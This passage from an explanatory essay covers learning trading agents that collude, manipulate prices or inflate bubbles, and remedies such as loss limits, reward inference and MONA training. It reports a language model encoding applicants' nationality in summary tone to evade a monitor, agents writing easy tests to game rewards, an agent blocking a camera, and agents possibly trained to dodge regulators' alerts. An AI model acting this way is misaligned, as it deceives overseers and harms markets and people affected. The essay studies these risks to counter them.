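The estimates for small orders have changed much less. In states where the last price movement was moderate, they eventually become the highest, and both agents start to place small orders. The next price movement is then moderate too, which returns the agents to a similar state, where small orders are again profitable. After a large price movement, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the agents place large orders. This "punishment" is left over from the competitive phase, but it still makes deviating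 costly.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) argues that programs that set the prices of goods can't learn to collude while their rivals choose at random, because a random rival never punishes anyone. Collusion can form only after the programs have mostly stopped exploring.

### Discarding large orders by mistake

More noise should make collusion harder, and the speculators' extra profit did shrink at first as the noise traders' orders grew. But when the orders became very large, the extra profit rose again, although the agents had stopped punishing each other. When the researchers forced one agent to deviate in this noisy market, its rival didn't react.

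The agents were making a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose both speculators buy 125 shares of the asset in the table. If one bought 188 instead, it would earn about $7.80 more on average. But in the noisy market, where noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares, the profit on 188 shares has a standard deviation of $37.50, so a few unlucky results can make the larger order look worse than the smaller one.

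An agent that underestimates the value of an order size stops choosing it, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. If the agent overestimates the value, it keeps choosing that size until further results bring the estimate down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. This affects large orders most because their results vary most. The agents end up trading cautiously, as if their reward included a risk penalty.

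This error depends strongly on the learning rate α, which sets how much each new result moves the estimate. With α = 0.01, random variation in profit alone gives the estimate for the 188-share order a typical error of about $2.70. With α = 0.1, the error is about $8.60, more than the $7.80 advantage the agent has to detect. In the noisy market, the agents kept 80% to 90% of the possible cartel gain at the highest α the researchers tested, and 10% to 20% at α = 0.001.

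Learning agents have shown similar caution in other simulations. Yang's discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* points to Q-learning market makers that fail to undercut each other's prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes work by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learning agents without memory still produced prices above the competitive level. Such agents can't punish rivals for undercutting, so the high prices came from errors in learning.

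Over-pruning also appeared at every level of noise when there were few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators must trade cautiously to avoid giving away their information. This leaves the price too noisy to reveal a deviation.

### The effect of γ and who pays

Dou and colleagues varied γ from 0.05 to 0.95. With little noise, raising γ increased the agents' collusive profit. It also made the market less liquid, so orders moved the price more, and left prices further from the assets' true values. This fits the patience condition, since the threat of future punishment is a stronger deterrent when agents give future profits more weight.

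With a lot of noise, γ had little effect. The agents can then infer almost nothing about what the rival did from the previous price, so the task is close to a contextual bandit, where γ doesn't change the best policy. A designer could weaken the punishment strategy by making the agents less patient, but this wouldn't correct the learning error.

The amount of noise also affects who loses money to the speculators. The table shows average profits per round in the main market, where the market maker roughly breaks even.

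| Standard deviation of noise traders' orders | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the speculators know the asset's value and the others don't. In the first row, only about 10 of the 108 comes from holding back. Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the noiseless example, competing speculators move the price 67% of the way to the asset's value, while speculators who earn three quarters of the cartel gain move it about 58% of the way.

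### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that colluding means having a secret agreement. By Brown's count, the Wharton paper uses forms of the word 322 times, while its abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Under their definition, agents collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Economists have long used the term "tacit collusion" for cases where competitors hold back without an agreement because they would be punished for deviating. Competition law has mostly focused on communication or shared intent, so behaviour that economists call collusion can be legal.

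Brown's objection is much stronger for the noisy market, where each agent ignores what the other does and so neither deters the other. Two traders who independently make the same mistake can meet the paper's definition of collusion, but the word is misleading in that case. It seems fair in the quiet market, because each agent's restraint depends on a price that reveals the other's behaviour, and the profits vanished when the agents could no longer see that price.

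The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better learning would reduce the shared mistake, but it might make the punishment strategy more effective, since that strategy depends on learning the right response to each price.

### Identical algorithms

Both speculators normally used the same algorithm with the same settings, which real competitors might not do, so Dou and colleagues also gave them different learning rates. In the quiet market, agents with rates of 0.001 and 0.1 still earned roughly 50% to 60% of the possible cartel gain. The punishment strategy can evidently work even when learning rates differ greatly, though both agents were Q-learners.

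In the noisy market, the better learner took most of the gain. The table shows each speculator's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level.

| Learning rates | First speculator | Second speculator |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| First 0.001, second 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Both 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each speculator earns more with a rate of 0.001 than with 0.1, whatever rate the other uses. Two firms that each choose the more profitable algorithm will therefore end up in the bottom row, with most of the extra profit gone.

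Dou and colleagues expect speculators to avoid this race, because everyone earns more with basic algorithms. In a further experiment, agents that could choose their own learning rates did settle on high ones. But a trading firm's researchers can improve an algorithm without rivals noticing, and nothing obvious would stop them, so profits that depend on everyone learning badly seem fragile.

Firms may still end up with similar agents if they buy them from the same supplier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same errors. A market may cope badly when many traders make the same mistake, even if it copes well with unrelated ones.

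In the quiet market, the speculators' share of the possible cartel gain fell as their number increased from four to nine. The paper reports that this share rose in the noisy market, although its theory predicts a fall there too.

### Millions or billions of rounds

The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. American stock exchanges are open for about 5.9 million seconds a year, so at one round a second, learning would take between three and a half and about 8,500 years. At one round a millisecond, it would take between five and a half hours and eight and a half years.

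Yang doubts that firms would train agents for so long or have enough observations to do so. Real market conditions also change, while the simulated market kept the same rules throughout. A strategy that takes a billion rounds to learn may no longer suit the market by the time the agent has learned it.

Some of the delay comes from the algorithm. With a table of separate Q-values, an agent that learns that 150 shares is a poor order learns nothing about 151. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* discusses algorithms that apply what they learn about one option to similar ones. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose gradually over a couple of years after pricing software spread. This suggests real pricing systems may not need millennia to learn, but petrol stations can see each other's prices, which makes deviations much easier to detect than in a financial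 market.

A firm could also train its agents in a simulator before using them. Dou and colleagues needed at most six hours on 400 processor cores to run all the sessions of an experiment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) argues that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market and uses agents trained in advance. It also points out that a firm could program the same punishment rule by hand.

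Training agents in advance avoids the problem of time, but the training may not be realistic. In the main experiments, the two agents learned together and then traded in the same market. Separate firms would each have to guess how the other's agent behaves, and an agent trained against a rival unlike the one it meets might punish normal trading or miss a deviation. Firms that used the same supplier for their agents would avoid much of this difficulty.

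These objections narrow the headline result. Patient agents can learn to use punishment to keep each other from trading aggressively if prices are revealing, the market is stable, and the agents have a very long time to adapt to each other. Whether any real market meets these conditions is unknown, partly because outsiders can't tell which traders use which algorithms.

### Manipulation that the designer supplies

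Colluding traders trade less aggressively than they could, while a manipulator trades or spreads information to move a price and profit from the movement. Researchers have trained agents that manipulate prices in simulations, but the experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the designers built in.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models two known tactics, spoofing and pinging. A spoofing trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they trade. A pinging trader places small orders to find out whether someone is trying to trade a large amount. In later work by Martínez-Miranda, the agent was given both tactics as possible actions and learned only when they were profitable. That can help explain what encourages manipulation, but it can't show that an agent would invent spoofing.

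*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), by Byrd, describes an agent that traded in a simulated market and controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other traders. The agent learned to increase its profit through the tone of its posts. For example, an agent that owns shares gains if a cheerful post persuades others to buy before it sells.

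Byrd's agent was rewarded for profit, and that was enough for it to learn to mislead others. The designer had given it a way to post on social media and an audience that reacted to the posts, and the agent discovered how to profit from those reactions. A trading agent with no access to social media couldn't have learned this, so the experiment is mainly a warning about what tools to give a profit-seeking agent.

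A designer can also give the agent a motive to manipulate prices by letting it gain outside the market it trades in. Many financial contracts pay according to a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. Suppose an agent owns a contract that pays $1,000 for every cent by which a share's average price for the day exceeds $50. If the agent raises the average by two cents by overpaying for shares, and loses $600 on them, it makes $1,400 overall.

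*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark, misleading others about market conditions. Manipulation was not one of the agent's listed actions, so it had to learn which trades would move the benchmark. Its reward also included the payoff from a contract, which made it worthwhile to lose money on those trades. If the reward had covered only trading profit, the same purchases would have lowered the agent's score.

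Real firms can have this motive too, because they often hold contracts tied to prices they can influence. A designer who rewards an agent for a firm's total profit across all its positions may create this incentive without noticing.

### Learning to push up a price

An agent has a reason to manipulate prices, even without an outside contract, if the trades themselves are profitable. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market in which a trade's lasting effect on the price grows much more slowly than the trade's size. Buying one share in each of 20 steps raises the price about 15 times as much as selling 20 shares at once lowers it. A trader can therefore profit by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling everything near the top. A temporary cost, which grows with the size of each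 trade, keeps the profit small.

The agent had 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares, so it could expect a profit only by moving the price. It trained with DDPG on 500 practice runs, without being told how trades affected prices. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, a pattern known as pump and dump.

At two low levels of volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit over 1,000 tests. A rival method, which was given the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters from 500 simulated orders, lost money on average. At the volatility the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's share price, which was more than five times higher, the agent's profit was indistinguishable from zero, as was the profit of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market.

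The set-up also did some of the agent's work. The simulator forced the sale at the end. The reward at each earlier step was

r = P·a − c·a²

where P is the price, a is the number of shares bought and c sets the temporary cost. Buying shares costs money, but this formula adds their price to the reward instead of subtracting it. The agent therefore had a reason to buy at every step, whether or not the purchases led to a profit later. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. This also makes money in their market, because falling and rising prices follow the same rule.

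The agent produced a manipulative pattern, but the direction of its trades came from the reward formula and the final sale came from the simulator. An agent rewarded with its actual cash gains and losses would have provided better evidence that pursuing profit leads to manipulation.

### Inflating a bubble together

A later paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), comes closest to showing manipulation that agents work out for themselves. Its market contains a few informed speculators, feedback traders who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

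The speculators use a more advanced kind of Q-learning. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that basic Q-learning only reacts to past outcomes, while this version includes a planning component that predicts how today's trades will affect later conditions. When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. The feedback traders then buy too, the speculators sell, and the price returns to the true value. The same can happen in reverse after bad news.

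A simplified example shows why this takes patience. Suppose a share is worth $100, and every 100 shares bought or sold move its price by $2. Two speculators buy 100 shares each at an average of $102, raising the price to $104. Feedback traders push it to $108. The speculators then sell together at an average of $106, and each earns $400.

Each speculator first buys at $2 more than a share is worth and later sells at $6 more than it is worth. If the sale comes five steps after the purchase, the plan is attractive only if 6·γ⁵ exceeds 2, which requires γ above about 0.80. A myopic agent that valued its shares at their true worth would never make the first purchase.

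The plan is also harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. At the top of the bubble, each speculator does better by selling first. In the example, the first to sell gets an average of $107 and earns $500, leaving $300 for the other. The paper calls this time inconsistency, the same problem that affects the mean-variance investor's plan. Punishment is weak because a speculator who deviates is difficult to penalise if no large bubble appears.

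The planning agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. Their coordination made the market more volatile. The price-trigger idea is the same as in the first paper, but here the agents have to coordinate when to buy and sell, as well as how much to trade.

The agents settled on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong, although this was not on their list of actions and no contract paid them for it. The designers did supply the planning component and the feedback traders. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, Mizuta found something similar in 2020, when a program that improved its strategies by imitating evolution discovered pump and dump in an artificial market with trend-following traders.

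Goldstein argues that results from such simulations should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people do, because the agents can't tell a simulation from a real market. That is true of a Q-learning table, but the other traders in the simulation also have to behave like real ones. Real trend followers who keep losing money may change their strategy or run out of funds, and a bubble is profitable only while enough of them keep buying.

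## Methods for correcting the objective and limiting the agent

When an agent inflates bubbles or exploits its simulator, the designer can change what it maximises or restrict what it may do. Most remedies make the agent's behaviour safer but somewhat less profitable.

### A limit on the worst losses

A risk penalty in the reward makes large losses expensive but never rules them out. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent instead maximises profit subject to a limit set by the designer. A natural limit for a trader is on the average loss in the worst cases, which risk managers call conditional value at risk (CVaR):

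maximise E[profit] subject to CVaR ≤ d

Here CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and d is the highest value the designer will accept.

Suppose an agent sells a kind of insurance. Each unit gains $2 on 98% of days and loses $50 on the other 2%, so it earns $0.96 a day on average. The worst 5% of days consist of the 2% with a crash and another 3% with the usual gain, so the CVaR of one unit is

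(0.02·50 − 0.03·2) / 0.05 = $18.80

With a limit of $1,000, the agent can sell about 53 units and earn about $51 a day. Halving the limit halves the profit.

Training usually combines the profit and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

E[profit] − ν·(CVaR − d)

The multiplier ν is the price of exceeding the limit. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise this total, and adjusts ν by

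ν ← max(0, ν + β·(CVaR − d))

where β is a small step size. The multiplier rises while losses are above the limit and falls when they are below it. With an ordinary penalty, the designer picks a weight and finds out afterwards how large the losses are. With a constraint, the designer picks the acceptable loss and training finds the weight.

Training doesn't always converge. In the insurance example, each extra unit adds 0.96 − 18.8·ν to the total, so the total is highest with as many units as possible when ν is below 0.051 and with none when it is above. The agent may therefore swing between these extremes and break the limit repeatedly during training, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

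To turn CVaR into something an agent can learn from, the algorithm can use the formula

CVaR = minimum over b of { b + E[max(0, loss − b)] / 0.05 }

The best b is the loss at the edge of the worst 5%. In the example, b is −2 (a gain of $2), and the formula again gives −2 + 0.02·52/0.05 = 18.8. For a fixed b, each case contributes its own term to the average. If losses build up over many steps, the state has to include the running loss.

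Rare losses are hard to learn about. A set of 100 training days has a 13% chance of containing no crash. Without a crash in the data, the estimated CVaR of one unit would be −$2, and the constraint would allow a position of any size.

Huang and colleagues' portfolio agent shows that an algorithm can learn a multiplier from market data. The agent earned more than an equal-weighted portfolio, but its constraint applied to average final wealth and didn't cap losses, so the result can't show how well a CVaR limit would work in trading.

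*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also describes shields, which are monitors that block unsafe actions. Nasdaq's fixed rule for unstable prices, which overrides its learned timer, works similarly. But the paper points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. A cartel, for example, may have very small losses and so stay within a loss limit.

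Limits that protect one firm can also harm the market. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, says that trading agents need built-in stop limits. But he also warns that similar stop-loss rules can make many firms sell at once, and cites flash crashes, in which high-frequency traders set off self-reinforcing waves of selling.

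### Inferring the reward from past trades

A designer can try to infer a reward from an investor's trades instead of writing one, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm receives a record of states and actions and looks for a reward that would make those actions optimal or nearly optimal.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Doubling a reward or adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change the best policy.

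The ambiguity matters when conditions change. Suppose an investor keeps half their wealth in stocks with a volatility of 20%. By Merton's formula, m/(κ·v), they might expect stocks to earn 5% a year above the safe rate and have a risk aversion κ of 2.5, or expect 8% and have a κ of 4. If an agent assumes that κ is 2.5 and makes its own forecast of 8%, it will put 80% of the money in stocks, while an investor whose κ is 4 would want only 50% there.

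Past trades may also reveal little about how heavily an investor discounts future returns. When trading is free and orders don't move prices, an investor who maximises expected profit makes the same trades at any discount factor γ.

Trading costs help only partly. In the Gârleanu-Pedersen model, an investor with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a cost parameter c of 100 times the risk aversion κ closes 5.6% of the gap between the current portfolio and the aim portfolio each day. An investor with γ = 0.99 and c of about 250 times κ trades at the same speed. If both face the same costs, the second investor is more patient and has about 40% of the first investor's risk aversion.

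Their use of forecasts would distinguish the two investors. If a one-day signal and a 20-day signal give equal forecasts for tomorrow, the first investor weights the 20-day signal 3.2 times as heavily as the one-day signal, and the second weights it 5.5 times as heavily. But the algorithm can measure this difference only if it is given the signals the investor was following.

Inferring goals from behaviour also risks treating mistakes as preferences. If an investor holds losing shares out of stubbornness, the algorithm may infer that they dislike realising losses, and the agent will learn to hold losing shares too. The agent could instead keep learning the person's preferences as they work together, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* notes that this requires strong assumptions about human rationality.

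A designer can also ask people to choose between pairs of possible actions and train a reward on their answers. Hall describes this as a way to bring a trading agent closer to its managers' preferences. But he warns that nobody knows exactly what the resulting reward function is, which makes it hard to check for faults that would be visible in a written formula.

### Giving less weight to uncertain rewards

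An agent can rely less on its reward in situations where the designer suspects the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does this with two measures of doubt: the disagreement among several value estimates that start from different random settings, and the disagreement among annotators who score the same action. As either measure grows, a filter reduces the weight of the reward. Despite its name, the method doesn't change the discount factor γ, so it doesn't shorten the agent's horizon.

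The method assumes that the average size of the gap between the written reward and the true one stays below some function that rises with both kinds of disagreement. Where the estimates and the annotators agree, the written reward should therefore be roughly right.

The experiments compared the method with nine other algorithms in small grid worlds and on simulated walking robots. The method reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% and remained competitive when the reward was correct. It also kept safety violations near zero when the researcher added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations. None of the tests involved trading. The annotators were also simulated, so it is unclear whether disagreement between real people would identify faulty rewards as effectively.

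For trading agents, the assumption would often fail. If a simulator fills orders of any size at the last traded price, every value estimate will include the resulting unrealistic profit. The estimates may also all understate the risk of selling insurance if none was trained on data that includes a crash. Disagreement among the estimates is more useful for detecting situations that are rare in the data than errors that affect all of it.

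A designer who adapts the idea for trading also has to account for its effect on losses. Halving the weight of an uncertain reward turns a $10 gain into a $5 gain, but it also turns a $10 loss into a $5 loss. Subtracting an amount that grows with the uncertainty would make both outcomes less attractive.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Collusion and bubbles take planning, so a shorter horizon could prevent some of them. But an agent with γ = 0 would also miss slow, legitimate trades. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by having an overseer supply the long view. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

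immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written formula or another AI model. The agent never learns from later rewards, but it can still learn to prepare for the future if the approval reflects the value of doing so.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise, a trick would earn approval because it worked, even if the overseer didn't understand it.

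### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on simulated loan decisions by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second copy of the model penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text.

The researchers generated the applications so that checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality gave it every time. An agent could therefore score higher by hiding the nationality in its summary.

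They trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and five random seeds for each. The ordinary agent scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, while the MONA agent scored about as well as it could without that information. Both avoided the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1.

To check whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and left everything else the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. In one example, the ordinary agent favourably described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and had expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left. The tone of the summary therefore indicated the applicant's nationality in the second step.

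At the first step, neither an honest summary nor a coded one is penalized. Ordinary training also credits the coded summary with the reward from the better loan decision that follows, so the agent learns to write it. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes two or more steps together to produce the high reward. MONA leaves out the later reward, so the coded summary has no advantage.

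The monitor may not have mattered much. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that training over both steps can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty teaches an agent to hide things.

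The hidden code returned when approval depended on outcomes. In this version, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as the summary's approval. Even with one-step training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

MONA also did better in a programming task that the researchers ran with ten seeds. The model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but its programs did poorly on the researchers' own tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

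### What one-step training would change in a market

A MONA agent has no incentive to restrain its trading now to avoid later punishment, so it wouldn't sustain the collusion seen in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. It could still make the learning errors seen in their high-noise market.

MONA might also discourage bubbles, depending on how the agent counts profit. In the earlier example, if the agent values its shares at their true worth, it loses $2 on each one it buys, so under MONA it would buy only if the overseer approved. But if the reward is mark-to-market profit, the agent immediately records a gain of $2 a share because its purchases raise the price to $104.

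That gain is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that recognised the test questions and returned stored answers. Under MONA, the agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If one step covered a whole day of trading, an agent could place misleading orders, profit from them and cancel them before the overseer judged anything.

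How much profit an agent gives up under MONA depends on what the overseer can foresee. For example, the slow signal from the discussion of trading costs earns about 2.6% after a trading cost of 0.30% if the agent holds the share until the signal fades. If the overseer counts only the next three days, the expected gain is 0.29%, which is less than the trading cost, so the agent doesn't buy and misses the entire 2.6%.

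If the overseer counts four days, the expected gain is 0.38%, and the agent buys. The next evening, the overseer again expects several days of gains, so the agent keeps the share. The agent can earn the full 2.6% even though the overseer never looks more than four days ahead. A short horizon may be enough, provided that the gains expected within it cover the cost of entering the trade.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a grid world where the agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. When the approval was accurate, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed to look further ahead to perform well, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera.

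Agents trained with MONA can't easily discover strategies that work for reasons no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues compare such strategies to a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder. In trading, some profitable patterns may be equally hard to explain, and an overseer would have to reject them along with patterns that exploit the simulator.

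An overseer could try to recover those profits by approving whatever made money in a backtest, but this bases approval on outcomes and can bring back the multi-step hacks. The reasoning checks in *Trade-R1* are closer to MONA's approval because they test whether the evidence supports a trade, although the system also rewards the resulting profit.

An agent trained one step at a time may still follow a long-term plan. A language model may already have learned to plan from its other training, and MONA only avoids rewarding it further for planning. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the AI systems of 2025 and didn't recommend MONA for them. Their experiments didn't include markets.

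### Testing duties and trading limits

Trading rules apply whatever objective the designer has chosen. In the EU, the MiFID II directive requires firms that trade with algorithms to test them, set trading limits and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

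These controls work well against an agent that suddenly sends a million orders, but less well against harmful strategies made up of ordinary trades. For example, the agent trained by Tsaknaki and colleagues pushed up the price through a series of purchases, and a firm could keep each purchase below any limit on order size.

A test on past prices would also miss this behaviour, because recorded prices don't react to the agent. Hall recommends testing agents in simulated markets with other learning agents, and searching for unusual conditions that change their behaviour abruptly. He also wants firms to repeat the tests, because an agent that keeps learning may forget the rules or change in response to other agents.

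Hall also suggests an easier precaution, in which a firm uses neural networks to find trading signals but leaves the trading to a simpler program. He believed in 2024 that firms were already doing this. The simpler program may earn less, but its managers can more easily predict what it will do.

### Proving intent

Some market offences depend on intent. American law defines spoofing as placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so regulators there don't always have to prove what the trader intended.

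Intent is hard to establish when an agent learned the conduct. A table of Q-values contains profit estimates but no stated purpose, and the designer may have asked only for profit and never considered spoofing. If a language model explains its trades, the explanation may not match the process that produced them.

As in the loan experiment, investigators could change one possible cause at a time. For example, they could retrain the agent in a simulator where other traders ignore cancelled orders. If the agent then stopped placing orders that it later cancels, those orders had probably been profitable because of their effect on other traders. This would help explain the agent's behaviour but wouldn't show that anyone at the firm intended it.

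Hall proposes holding trading managers responsible. A manager who chooses a complex agent over a simpler one would be responsible for the consequences of that complexity, and couldn't excuse the agent's conduct by saying that it departed from a simplified explanation. The main question would then be how the manager chose and supervised the agent. Hall's approach seems fairer than letting a firm escape responsibility because nobody understood its software, though it may discourage firms from using agents that would have been harmless.

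Managers could also build the rules into training. Hall cites a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model learns to follow a written list of principles, and suggests that trading agents could learn from the regulator's rule book in the same way. Firms would then have to test whether a trained agent was obeying the rules or "just not getting caught". This is hard to test. The monitor could not tell MONA's honest loan agent from the one with a hidden code.

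### What supervisors have proposed

Supervisors have mostly warned about harm that autonomous trading agents might cause, rather than reporting actual harm. In a 2024 speech, Hall imagined an agent that profits by predicting other traders' orders. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and act to make a shock worse. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* quotes a similar warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which added that models could contribute to collusion or manipulation.

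In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to the journalist Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026, the Bank said in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms did not yet appear to have adopted more advanced forms of AI.

By November 2026, Hall was again warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The same month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different firms respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

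Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has discussed possible remedies, and a news report carried by Euronext says the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The report also cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, though Breeden said trading firms mostly used them for lower-risk operational tasks.

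A market-wide halt would stop agents from reacting to one another, but it would also trap investors who needed to sell for ordinary reasons. If traders expected a halt, some might rush to sell before it began. An agent trained with such a rule in its simulator could learn to do the same.

In Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, Breeden says relying on a person to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". This is also a problem for MONA if the overseer is a person and the agent trades every second. During training, though, the overseer can take as long as needed, or a model trained on people's judgments can score the actions.

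US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, and that reliance on AI models could lead to herding. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also reports that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed named AI as a major risk to the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents in particular.

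Regulators may use AI agents themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, is exploring them as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, according to its *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. The FCA already receives about a billion rows of data a day. Such a system could search for patterns across firms that no single firm can see, including signs of collusion. But if trading firms learned what triggered its alerts and trained their agents to avoid them, the agents might learn to continue the conduct it was meant to detect without being caught.
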